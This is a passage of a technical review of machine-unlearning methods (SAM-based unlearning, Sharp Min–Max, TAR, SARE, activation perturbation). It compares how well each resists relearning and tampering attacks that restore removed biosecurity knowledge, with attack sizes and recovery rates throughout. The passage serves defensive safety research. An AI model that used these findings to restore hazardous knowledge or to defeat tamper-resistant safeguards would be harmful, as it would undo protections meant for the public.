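SAM halves the highest forget loss nearby. The curvature of this forget loss is 100 everywhere, so SAM cannot have found a flatter region. Instead, it increased forgetting, which raised the retain loss, and ordinary training with a much smaller λ would have reached nearly the same weights. A language model has billions of weights and may well have flatter regions, but a gain from SAM at a fixed λ can come from either a flatter region or more forgetting.

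### Settings and the perturbation radius

Fan and colleagues usually set the radius ρ to 0.01, which they chose by searching between 0.001 and 0.1. As ρ approaches zero, the shifted weights approach the original ones and the method reduces to its base loss. If ρ is very large, the linear approximation behind step 2 no longer describes the loss at the shifted point, and the forget gradient computed there may have little to do with the model being trained.

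The radius needs tuning, because at ρ = 0.1, the top of the range, the utility score was only 23.91 out of 100. Fan and colleagues write that such a large radius weakens forgetting, but their table shows the damage in utility. A researcher who chose ρ by resistance to relearning alone could therefore end up with a model that has lost much of its general ability.

The effect of a given radius depends on the scale of the weights and on how many of them training is allowed to change. A researcher who reuses 0.01 on a new model or with a new base loss may therefore not get the method's best results.

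### Relearning biosecurity knowledge

In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They then run relearning attacks with a few texts from the forget set and measure unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.75.

The original model scores about 0.36. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, give its accuracy as 64.4%, which they take from earlier work. With that figure, the results can be turned into the share of the forgetting that survives an attack:

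$$\text{share surviving}=\frac{\text{effectiveness after the attack}-0.36}{\text{effectiveness before the attack}-0.36}$$

NPO+SAM starts from about 0.74, close to chance. The table assumes the same starting point for NPO.

| | NPO | NPO+SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness after 20 samples | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Share of forgetting that survives | 55% | 89% |
| Effectiveness after 60 samples | 0.37 | 0.45 |
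| Share of forgetting that survives | 3% | 24% |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.44 | 0.42 |

SAM makes a large difference against the small attack. After 20 samples, the NPO model answers 43% of the questions correctly and the NPO+SAM model 30%, not far above guessing. After 60 samples, the NPO model has nearly returned to its accuracy before unlearning. The NPO+SAM model answers 55% correctly, so the attacker has recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that unlearning removed. SAM raises the number of samples the attacker needs, but 60 is still very few.

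The remaining gap of 0.08 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. WMDP has 1,273 biosecurity questions, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.02. This standard error excludes variation from the choice of relearning texts and from the training runs, which could be larger.

SAM itself seems to reduce utility only slightly, lowering MMLU accuracy by two points. Most of the loss comes from NPO, which had already lowered accuracy by about 14 points, whereas RMU lowered it by only one point in the WMDP benchmark's original experiments.

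Two models can have equal effectiveness scores before the attack even if one has forgotten better than the other. Once a model is guessing, its score cannot go above 0.75 except by luck or a systematic preference for wrong answers, but training can still lower the forget loss. As in the one-weight example, NPO+SAM could have lowered it further at the same λ, leaving the attacker with more to undo. The scores don't distinguish this from a change in sharpness.

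*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) re-examines unlearning on WMDP and also finds that multiple-choice scores often overstate its success, because they don't measure what the model writes when it answers freely. A model that scores 0.70 after an attack may no longer choose the right letter, but its written answers could still contain some of the knowledge.

Other methods have since done better on this test. The addition to NPO proposed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) keeps effectiveness at 0.64 after 60 samples, compared with the 0.45 that Fan and colleagues report for NPO+SAM. Both papers report that NPO alone falls to 0.37.

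### The other smoothing techniques

Fan and colleagues also combine NPO with randomized smoothing, a gradient penalty, curvature regularization and weight averaging. The first three replace the forget gradient in the algorithm above but keep the retain gradient, while weight averaging changes neither. They report that these techniques also improve resistance to relearning, so the benefit does not depend on SAM's particular perturbation.

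This fits their explanation that smoothness is what helps, but doesn't prove it. Each technique also changes the effective strength of forgetting, and the settings don't give perturbations of equal size. A ranking of the five would therefore reflect how well each was tuned as much as the techniques themselves. The techniques also differ in how much compute they need. With three noise draws, randomized smoothing takes four gradients per step (three forget and one retain), one more than SAM. Weight averaging takes two, the same as NPO.

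### RMU, unrelated data and novels

SAM helps much less when the base loss is RMU. Fan and colleagues' experiment with layers connects this to RMU training only three layers. If SAM shifts only the weights that RMU trains, it lowers sharpness only with respect to those weights, but an attacker can fine-tune every layer.

For example, suppose the forget loss is ½(x² + 100y²), where x is a weight in a layer that RMU trains and y is a weight in a layer that it leaves frozen. At the minimum, changing x by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.005, so the loss looks flat when SAM perturbs x. Changing y by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, but SAM never perturbs y, so it cannot detect this steepness at any radius.

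Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also undo much of RMU's unlearning. Shankar and colleagues describe earlier work in which as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities. Those examples cannot have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the update removed whatever was blocking it. A customer who adapts a model to a new task could do this by accident.

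Fan and colleagues therefore also attack their models by fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forget set, and report that smoothing helps here too. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* finds that vulnerability to relearning on the forgotten subject differs substantially from vulnerability to fine-tuning on other subjects, so robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other. The direction of the weight changes may partly explain this difference. SAM perturbs the weights along the gradient of the forget loss, which resembles a step of relearning on forget text. Fine-tuning on mathematics or news can move the weights in directions that SAM didn't perturb.

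Fan and colleagues also use MUSE to test whether the same defence works for text that a model has learned to recite. The attacker fine-tunes on some of the forgotten news articles or Harry Potter passages, and the researchers check whether the model can again recite the text and answer factual questions about it. They again find that SAM and the other smoothing techniques improve resistance. However, the paper's text and the caption of the relevant figure give different numbers of relearning samples, so the size of the gain on MUSE is hard to compare with the 20-sample and 60-sample results on WMDP.

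Smoothing the forget loss also makes unlearned models more resistant to adversarial prompts, although these leave the weights unchanged.

### Simulating a longer attack

SAM perturbs the weights by only one short step, whereas a real attacker takes many. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), a defence that runs whole fine-tuning attacks during training and trains the model to withstand them.

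They assume that the developer publishes the weights and that an attacker can change them freely within a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers who could afford a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since those attackers could train their own unprotected model. They also exclude prompt-based attacks.

TAR has two phases. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as an existing unlearning method. It needn't withstand tampering, but Tamirisa and colleagues found it crucial for good safety scores before any attack. The second phase minimizes

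$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{retain}\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and a low tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ means that the attack has failed. At each outer step the algorithm draws several attacks from a collection and runs each for several steps of fine-tuning. It computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at each set of attacked weights and averages these gradients. It then adds a retain gradient from the original weights and updates the original weights with the sum.

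Calculating how a small change in θ would alter the end point of a long attack takes a lot of compute. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ, and applies the gradient computed at the shifted weights directly to the original ones. SAM makes the same simplification when it drops second-order terms. If the simulated attack is a single gradient step of length ρ against the forget loss, and the tamper-resistance loss is that same forget loss, TAR's update has the same forget gradient as forget-side SAM. TAR extends this approach to attacks with many steps and to different kinds of attacker.

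The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximize the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make this loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, but it was low in later steps, so the attacker recovered quickly. An unbounded loss can reward this behaviour. For example, suppose training maximizes the average loss over a five-step attack. Losses of 50, 2, 2, 2 and 2 average 11.6, which is higher than a steady loss of 8, even though the attacker ends with a working model.

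For hazardous knowledge they instead maximize the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TR}=-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. Because of this limit, a huge value at one step can't make up for failure at the others. After enough training with this loss, the simulated attacker failed at every step of its run.

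The retain term combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had before the second phase. This distance penalty resembles RMU's retain loss. A retain term is essential because overwriting the model's weights with noise would make it perfectly resistant to tampering but also useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which differed in learning rate, optimizer, batch size and data, among other things. Many of these attacks were absent from training, and the researchers included some in the test because they had broken earlier versions of the method. Averaged over the attacks, TAR resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards with similar MMLU accuracy. This test is much broader than one pass over 20 to 60 texts, but an average can hide a single very effective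 attack, which would be enough for a real attacker.

### Is SAM as robust as TAR at a fraction of the cost?

The July 2026 survey by Shankar and colleagues, citing Fan and colleagues, says that NPO+SAM matches TAR's robustness and runs more than 600 times faster. But the preprint of Fan and colleagues' paper mentions TAR only as related work and doesn't report its robustness or running time. If the comparison is theirs, it must come from a later version.

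A 600-fold difference in speed between NPO+SAM and TAR is plausible. NPO+SAM takes 125 steps and computes three gradients in each, for a total of 375. Tamirisa and colleagues show TAR runs of 750 outer steps. If each outer step contained one simulated attack of 100 fine-tuning steps, plus one tamper-resistance gradient and one retain gradient, the total would be 76,500 gradients, about 200 times as many as NPO+SAM. Four such attacks per outer step would raise the ratio to about 800. These attack settings are only illustrative, and actual times also depend on batch size, text length and hardware.

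The claim of equal robustness needs stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues tested NPO+SAM with short attacks on one subject, and 24% of the forgetting remained after an attack with 60 samples. TAR's results are averages over biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, under attacks that can last hundreds of steps, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly. A fair test would attack both defences on the same model until at least one failed, because two methods can look equally robust under an attack too weak to break either.

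### Hallucinated objects in image captions

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that describe images. Such models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, and the paper treats this habit as something to unlearn. The forget set consists of phrases about absent objects, selected using an automatic score for how well each phrase matches the image.

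Their method, SARE, flips the sign of the ordinary training loss on these phrases, so a lower forget loss again means more forgetting. It shifts the weights in the direction that makes the false phrases more likely, then computes the forget gradient at the shifted weights. It computes two retain losses at the unshifted weights, one for correctly described objects and one for fluent whole answers. Apart from having two retain losses, SARE is the same as forget-side SAM.

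Fang and colleagues compare SARE with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method whose data selection they reuse. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning on 60 / 100 / 140 samples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 45.8 / 46.5 / 48.9 | 48.2 |
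| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 / 35.4 / 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 / 55.2 / 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 42.3 / 44.9 / 45.8 | 47.2 |

(LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning a model through small added matrices.)

On LLaVA, relearning on 140 samples reversed nearly all of EFUF's improvement but almost none of SARE's. SARE's relearning scores changed no more than chance could explain with 1,600 test images. SARE's advantage was smaller on mPLUG-Owl, where it kept 74% of its improvement after 140 samples, compared with 40% for EFUF. SARE's error rate there was also still rising with each larger attack.

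Before the relearning attack, SARE also had a lower rate of faulty captions than EFUF, by 7.4 percentage points on LLaVA and 6.3 on mPLUG-Owl, which explains part of its advantage afterwards. But the attack also did less harm to SARE. On mPLUG-Owl, relearning with 140 samples raised the rate by 8.5 points for SARE and 15.5 for EFUF. On LLaVA, SARE's captions scored slightly lower for informativeness before the attack, at 92.1 against 93.5, although they matched reference captions more closely.

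## Making the retain loss flat and the forget loss sharp

Forget-side SAM looks for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten. Sharp Min–Max instead tries to make the forget loss sharp, so that the forgetting depends on the exact values of some of the weights. It also flattens the retain loss. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) derives the method from a theory of how image classifiers memorize their training data, and all of its experiments use image classifiers rather than language models.

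### Signal and noise

The theory describes a small two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. One patch of each image holds the signal, a pattern φ that identifies the class in every image, and the other patches hold random noise ξᵢ that occurs only in image i. In photographs of cats, the signal might be the shape of the ears, and the noise might be a scratched table leg in one picture. The network can classify a training image correctly by learning either its signal or its noise, but only the signal helps with new images.

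Leaving out some constants, each filter in the network has the weights

$$w = w_0 + \kappa\,\frac{\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert^2} + \sum_i \zeta_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}$$

where w₀ is the random starting point, κ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ζᵢ how far it has memorized the noise of image i. Good training raises κ and keeps the ζᵢ small.

Earlier work had proved that SAM keeps them small in this kind of network. This happens because of the rectified units. Suppose a unit responds to the noise in a training image with an activation of 0.3, and a higher activation would make the correct label more likely. SAM's perturbation raises the loss, so it pushes the activation down, say by 1, to −0.7. The unit's output and gradient are then both zero, so SAM's update does not make the unit memorize the noise. Ordinary training computes the gradient at 0.3 and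 memorizes the noise a little more.

For an image in the forget set, unlearning by gradient ascent reverses the sign of the loss, so the same perturbation raises the activation to 1.3. The unit stays active, and the update uses the noise. SAM therefore loses its resistance to noise on the forget set. Tang and Khanna prove that noise learned from this set can grow with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, as it does in ordinary training, whereas noise learned from the retain set stays below a constant.

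The proof assumes Gaussian noise, correct labels and a forget set smaller than half the data. It also gives only rates of growth, so two methods with the same rate can still differ greatly. In the experiments, SAM forgot clearly less than ordinary gradient descent, although the theory gives both the same rate of overfitting to the forget set.

### How much weight the retain data need

The analysis concerns NegGrad, a form of GradDiff with adjustable weights:

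$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,L(\theta\mid D_r) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta\mid D_f)$$

L is the ordinary prediction loss, so a higher L on the forget set means more forgetting. Dividing by 1 − α gives the weighted objective with λ = α/(1 − α). Tang and Khanna use α = 0.99, or λ = 99, for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

The weighting is less lopsided than it looks, because each training step draws equally many images from the retain and forget sets. With 47,000 images to retain and 3,000 to forget, each forget image comes up about 16 times per pass through the retained images. At α = 0.94, the retained share of the data, every image has the same total weight over a pass. The theory requires α to be at least this high. At α = 0.99, a forget image has a total weight of 0.16 per pass and a retained image 0.99.

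Since SAM learns the signal faster, it should need a smaller α than ordinary training. According to the theory, the ratio of the two required weights grows with the squared strength of the signal. This can't hold for arbitrarily strong signals, because both weights lie between 0.5 and 1, so their ratio is below 2. It is safer to conclude only that a developer who uses SAM can put more weight on forgetting.

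Tang and Khanna's experiments support the predicted direction. When they lowered α, models trained and unlearned with ordinary gradient descent collapsed first, and those that used adaptive SAM for both stages lasted longest. Collapse began while α was still above the retained share of the data, so the sizes of the retain and forget sets aren't enough to choose α.

### The two objectives

Adding SAM to NegGrad improved accuracy on the retained images but weakened forgetting. On one CIFAR-100 forget set, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 98.9% on the retained images and from 60.3% to 80.1% on the images to forget. Tang and Khanna concluded that overfitting, though harmful in learning, may be useful when a model has to forget particular examples. They therefore split the weights into a retain part θᵣ and a forget part θ_f and train each with its own objective.

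Write $\ell_r = \alpha L(\theta\mid D_r)$ and $\ell_f = -(1-\alpha)L(\theta\mid D_f)$, so that a low forget loss $\ell_f$ means more forgetting. The objectives are

$$\min_{\theta_r}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_r(\theta+\delta)$$

$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\ell_f(\theta)-\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)-\ell_f(\theta)\Big]$$

The first objective is ordinary SAM. In the second, the bracket is the sharpness of the forget loss, and subtracting it favors a sharper loss. (The paper's formula shows the forget loss as a plain L; the sign that turns learning into forgetting appears in the algorithm.) If the perturbation $\hat\delta$ is held fixed, as in SAM, the gradient of the second objective is $2\nabla\ell_f(\theta)-\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\hat\delta)$.

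Sharpness maximization comes from *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), which found that classifiers trained with SAM were more vulnerable to membership attacks than those trained without it.

Suppose a model can reach either of two minima of the forget loss, near which the loss is ½·100·x² and ½·1·x² respectively, and let ρ = 0.1. The table gives the lowest value of each objective near each minimum.

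| Objective on the forget loss | Steep minimum | Shallow minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-side SAM | 0.5 | 0.005 | shallow |
| Sharp Min–Max | −1 | −0.01 | steep |

Sharp Min–Max also stops before reaching the minimum. Its objective is lowest at a distance of exactly ρ from the minimum, because the loss rises faster there. Near the steep minimum, this leaves a forget loss of 0.5, and a further move of 0.1 raises it to 2. After forget-side SAM, the forget loss is 0, and the same move raises it to 0.5. Gradient ascent has no minimum, so real runs will look different, but the example shows what reversing the sign optimizes for.

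### The mask and the algorithm

To split the weights, Tang and Khanna run the trained model once over the forget set, sum the gradients for each weight, and rank the weights by the absolute value of that sum. They assign 30% of the weights to the forget part for CIFAR-100 and 5% for ImageNet, reasoning that a network of the same size has more spare capacity for the easier dataset.

It is unclear which end of the gradient ranking the method uses. In the text, the forget part is assigned the weights that matter most for the forget images, meaning those with the largest gradients, but the pseudocode selects the weights whose gradients fall below the cutoff. At 30%, the two selections have no weights in common.

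With the mask fixed, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of $\ell_r$ on a batch of retained images and shift the weights a distance ρ along it.
2. Compute the retain gradient at the shifted weights, restore the weights, and update only the retain part.
3. Compute the gradient of $\ell_f$ on a batch of forget images and shift the weights along it, which undoes some forgetting.
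4. Compute the forget gradient there, restore the weights, and update only the forget part, in the direction that increases sharpness.

The mask restricts the updates in steps 2 and 4 but not the shifts in steps 1 and 3. Each iteration computes four gradients instead of NegGrad's two, and the measured running time was about double NegGrad's. A faster variant, which takes the perturbation from the optimizer's momentum, took about 1.3 times as long as NegGrad, but its average score on CIFAR-100 was 80.1, compared with 87.9 for Sharp Min–Max with adaptive SAM.

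Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the pseudocode calls the same two functions for the retain and forget optimizers and doesn't show how the forget optimizer reverses the sharpness term. Someone who used a standard SAM optimizer as the forget optimizer would flatten the forget loss and end up with forget-side SAM on a subset of the weights.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Tang and Khanna built three forget sets for each dataset, grouping images by how strongly a model memorizes them. Each set had 3,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 60,000 for ImageNet. An image's memorization score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. An unusual photograph scores high because only a model trained on it classifies it correctly,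 while a typical one scores close to zero.

They combine the results into a single score, called tug-of-war. If R, F and T are the unlearned model's accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, and stars mark those of a model retrained without the forget set, then

$$\text{ToW}=\big(1-(R^*-R)\big)\big(1-(F-F^*)\big)\big(1-(T^*-T)\big)$$

A model that matches the retrained one scores 1 (100%). The table gives scores for models with ordinary pretraining, and methods with SAM use ρ = 0.1.

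| Method | CIFAR-100, high / medium / low memorization | ImageNet, high / medium / low memorization |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 78.3 / 83.3 / 83.7 | 78.8 / 84.2 / 88.5 |
| NegGrad with SAM | 81.3 / 75.1 / 94.2 | 77.9 / 83.0 / 92.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max's split, SGD version | 70.8 / 76.7 / 82.9 | 73.4 / 80.9 / 86.3 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 90.6 / 91.0 / 92.5 | 86.5 / 86.8 / 90.0 |

Sharp Min–Max scored about nine points higher than NegGrad with SAM on highly memorized images from both datasets, but slightly lower on the least memorized ones. Repeated runs on ImageNet varied by a few tenths of a point, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

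Splitting the weights does not help by itself, since the SGD version scored below plain NegGrad on all six forget sets. The last row adds SAM on the retain part and sharpness maximization on the forget part at the same time. Isolating what the sharp forget loss contributes would require a version with SAM on the retain part and ordinary gradient ascent on the forget part.

The score itself is also generous to aggressive forgetting. It treats a forget accuracy below the retrained model's as an improvement, although a model that had never seen the images wouldn't do so badly on them. Working back from the published scores, a retrained model classifies about 3% of the highly memorized CIFAR-100 images correctly, 57.5% of the medium ones and nearly all of the least memorized ones. Two versions of Sharp Min–Max on the medium set show the effect:

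| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 100 |
| Sharp Min–Max, SAM (ρ = 0.1) | 97.4 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 91.0 |
| Sharp Min–Max, adaptive SAM (ρ = 0.1) | 91.2 | 42.7 | 65.9 | 96.0 |

The SAM version is closer to the retrained model on all three accuracies but scores five points lower. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, one score reached 103.4. Tang and Khanna chose signed differences to avoid penalizing an unlearned model that is more accurate than the retrained one on test images, but signed differences also raise the score of a model that forgets too much.

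The advantage also depends on the task. Sharp Min–Max was not the best method on the simpler CIFAR-10, and they suspect that deliberate overfitting is too aggressive there. On the vision transformer, it scored higher on average than NegGrad with adaptive SAM (91.8 vs. 83.1) but lower on the highly memorized images (76.3 vs. 82.9), where it should do best. The size of the forget part mattered less. Raising it from 30% to 50% on CIFAR-100 increased the average score from 87.9 to 89.6.

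Tang and Khanna plot the loss while moving the whole model along two directions, and measure how much of the surrounding area stays near the original loss. By this measure, Sharp Min–Max with SAM was generally flatter than the SGD version, on both forget and test images. The plots don't confirm that sharpness maximization made the forget loss sharper. The forget part of the model could still be sharp on its own, because moving all the weights mixes the two parts together.

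They also ran a relearning attack, fine-tuning each CIFAR-100 model for one pass over the entire forget set. At the lowest learning rate, forget accuracy rose by 8.6 points after NegGrad and 8.3 after Sharp Min–Max with adaptive SAM. At the highest learning rate, it rose by 12.8 and 12.7 points. Sharp Min–Max was thus about as easy to reverse as NegGrad, which has no defence against relearning. Unlearning with random labels and adaptive SAM held up better, with increases of 6.2 points at the lowest rate and 8.4 at the highest.

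Those figures are averages over the three forget sets, and they understate the recovery. Accuracy on the least memorized images was already around 97%, so it could rise by only about 3 points. For the average to reach 12.7, the other two sets must have gained about 17 points each.

### Do the two methods disagree?

On paper they do. The clearest way to see it is in the notation of Choi and colleagues, where a high forget loss L means more forgetting. Their method, SAUL, looks for the nearby weights at which the forgotten text is easiest to recover, and raises the loss there:

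$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)$$

This is the same treatment of the forget set as in forget-side SAM, with the signs reversed. Leaving out the constant 1 − α, Sharp Min–Max's forget objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta_f}\;\Big[2L(\theta\mid D_f)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)\Big]$$

The loss at the most recoverable nearby point now has a minus sign, so one objective penalizes weights from which a short step brings the knowledge back, while the other rewards them. The objectives don't conflict on the retain set, where SAUL and Sharp Min–Max both apply ordinary SAM.

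These objectives serve different goals. Fan and colleagues want unlearned models to resist relearning. Tang and Khanna want to remove particular samples, as a privacy request might require, with little effect on everything else, and they judge success mainly by accuracy immediately after unlearning. They argue for overfitting only for such requests and say that forgetting an abstract concept still requires generalization.

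Even for particular samples, a forget loss that is sharp in the weights may not produce forgetting that is narrow in the inputs. Sharpness means that the loss changes quickly when the weights move, but the developer wants forgetting that affects one image or sentence and spares similar ones. The usual link between the two is that sharp minima tend to generalize worse, but the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues shows that this link is weak.

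### One sentence and one common fact

Suppose a model has memorized the sentence "The door code at 9 Alder Lane is 4471" from a single leaked email. A model retrained without the email wouldn't know the code. The developer wants to make the model less likely to complete the sentence with 4471, without changing anything else it knows about doors and addresses. Overfitting to the sentence does little harm here, because the model could have learned the code in few other ways. An attacker who already has the sentence gains nothing by fine-tuning on it.

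A sharp forget loss is a reasonable choice for this case as long as nobody trains the model further. If the developer publishes the weights, someone could fine-tune on other emails from the same leak and recover the code. A customer might also recover it by accident while adapting the model to a new task. The developer then needs forgetting that is both narrow and stable, but Sharp Min–Max makes the forget loss sharp, and stability requires it to be flat.

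The fact that aspirin thins the blood appears in thousands of documents. If someone asks for one of those documents to be removed, a model retrained without it would still know the fact, so there is almost nothing to unlearn. If the developer wants to remove the fact itself, the model must fail to answer however the question is worded. A model that overfitted to a few training sentences during unlearning may no longer complete them but still answer a question about aspirin and surgery. An attacker can also restore the fact more easily, since any medical textbook supplies text for relearning. The developer therefore needs forgetting that generalizes across wordings, and also a flat forget loss if others can fine-tune the model.

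Tang and Khanna's image results fit this reasoning in part. On ResNet-50, Sharp Min–Max had its largest gains on highly memorized photographs, which resemble the door code. NegGrad with SAM did better on typical photographs, which resemble the aspirin fact. But all the methods in the table above still classified nearly all of the typical images correctly, as a retrained model would. The scores on that set therefore mostly reflect how well each method protected the other images, and don't show which method could remove a common fact.

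The two approaches therefore conflict only when someone wants to remove a particular sample from a model that others can change. For hazardous knowledge in downloadable models, the case for a flat forget loss is stronger.

### Letting the forget loss choose the perturbation

*Unlearning-Aware Minimization*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the conference NeurIPS in 2025, uses the forget set to choose the perturbation and the retain set to train the model. Here the forget loss is again the prediction loss L, so a high value means more forgetting. The method first shifts the weights in the direction that raises this loss, then uses the gradient at the shifted weights to lower the retain loss. With SAM's one-step approximation for the shift, the quantity it lowers is

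$$L\big(\theta+\hat\delta\mid D_r\big),\qquad \hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta\mid D_f)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta\mid D_f)\rVert}$$

This shift removes knowledge, unlike the one in forget-side SAM, and training then repairs the damage to performance on the retain set. The method is a way to forget with less of that damage, and it does not simulate a relearning attack.

Kim and colleagues report that the method outperforms existing ones on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. The WMDP results are evidence from language models, which the original Sharp Min–Max paper lacks. Good scores on these benchmarks don't show that the method resists relearning.

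*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) notes that when the gradients of the forget and retain losses have similar directions, a perturbation that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss, and the retain update first has to undo that increase. For example, if the retain gradient has length 2, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.6 and the perturbation's length ρ is 0.1, the perturbation raises the retain loss by about 0.1 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

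The paper's own method, ROSU, removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient:

$$g_\perp=g_f-\frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

A short shift along $g_\perp$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation. In the example, it still raises the forget loss 80% as much as the original shift of the same length. ROSU uses this direction both to choose where to compute the retain gradient and, with a larger step, to do the forgetting. If the forget and retain gradients are nearly parallel, little of the forget gradient is left, and a shift that avoids raising the retain loss achieves little forgetting.

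### Choosing weights by their curvature

Sharp Min–Max selects weights by the size of their gradients on the forget set. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, select them by curvature instead. For each weight they compute the second derivative of the original training loss at the trained model,

$$s_i=\frac{\partial^2 L(\theta\mid D_r\cup D_f)}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

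which is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. They then update only the weights with the smallest values. Their abstract and experimental set-up name the largest values, but the derivation, the main figure and the conclusion all support the smallest.

One justification comes from an earlier unlearning method that changes the weights in a single step:

$$\theta_u=\theta-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

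H is the Hessian of the training loss, and a lower forget loss means more forgetting. If H is diagonal, each weight's step is its gradient divided by its curvature. If two weights have equal gradients, one with curvature 1 moves 100 times as far as one with curvature 100. Updating only the flattest weights keeps the largest steps and avoids inverting the whole matrix.

The other justification concerns relearning. Malekmohammadi and colleagues argue that a weight in a wide minimum of the training loss can't also be in a wide minimum of the forget loss, so unlearning should change it first. This doesn't follow from curvature alone. If the forget loss is the negated training loss on the same examples, a weight that barely affects one barely affects the other, and may be a poor choice for storing or removing information.

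In their experiments, the researchers repaired image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. In the main CIFAR-10 test, 2,500 of 50,000 training images had random labels, and they applied one corrective step to a single layer, chosen by its average curvature. Accuracy on new images was 86.7%, compared with 85.2% for the same step on the last layer and 84.0% for fine-tuning the whole model on the clean data. With 5,000 wrong labels, the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 83.0%. The gains over the last layer, 1.5 and 1.3 points, are suggestive at best because the reported spreads are between 0.65 and 1.1 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, correcting the flattest of four layers also gave the largest improvement.

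These tests cover choosing a layer, which is much coarser than ranking millions of individual weights. They include no language model and no relearning attack, so only the argument supports the claim about robustness.

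## Perturbing activations instead of weights

SAM and Sharp Min–Max perturb a model's weights during training. Another family of methods perturbs its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. If we split the model at some layer, the first part turns a text x into activations $h=f_\theta(x)$, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those into predictions. An activation perturbation replaces h with h + δ, which $g_\theta$ then takes as its input. Unlike a weight change, which applies to every text, δ can be different for each text or even each token.

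Unlearning methods perturb activations in three ways. RMU makes the model forget by training it toward a displaced activation. Latent adversarial training searches for the activation change that best restores the unlearned knowledge and trains the model to withstand it. Random Noise Augmentation adds random noise to activations to make the model less sensitive.

| Method | Activation used in training | Layer | Text |
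|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | moves h towards a fixed random direction cu | one chosen layer | forget |
| Latent adversarial training | h + δ, with δ chosen to bring the knowledge back | just before RMU's layer, or several layers | forget |
| Random Noise Augmentation | original model's activation plus random noise | one layer | retain |

### A random direction as the target

RMU's target cu replaces the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* also tests a variant that literally perturbs the activation, with a target equal to the original activation plus a random vector of fixed length.

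The paper uses this idea to connect RMU with NPO. Let L be the prediction loss on forget text, so a higher L means more forgetting. If L curves upwards around the activation h, adding small random noise to h raises L on average, just as noise in the weights does. NPO raises L directly. However, this argument holds only for small noise, and RMU works by moving h far.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize RMU's developers for choosing its layers by trial and error. To choose layers for KUDA, they corrupt the input, restore one component's activation at a time, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. KUDA then updates the layers identified by this test and pushes forget-text activations away from their original values. They report a 1.7% loss of general ability on WMDP and a 3.1% loss on MUSE.

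### Latent adversarial training

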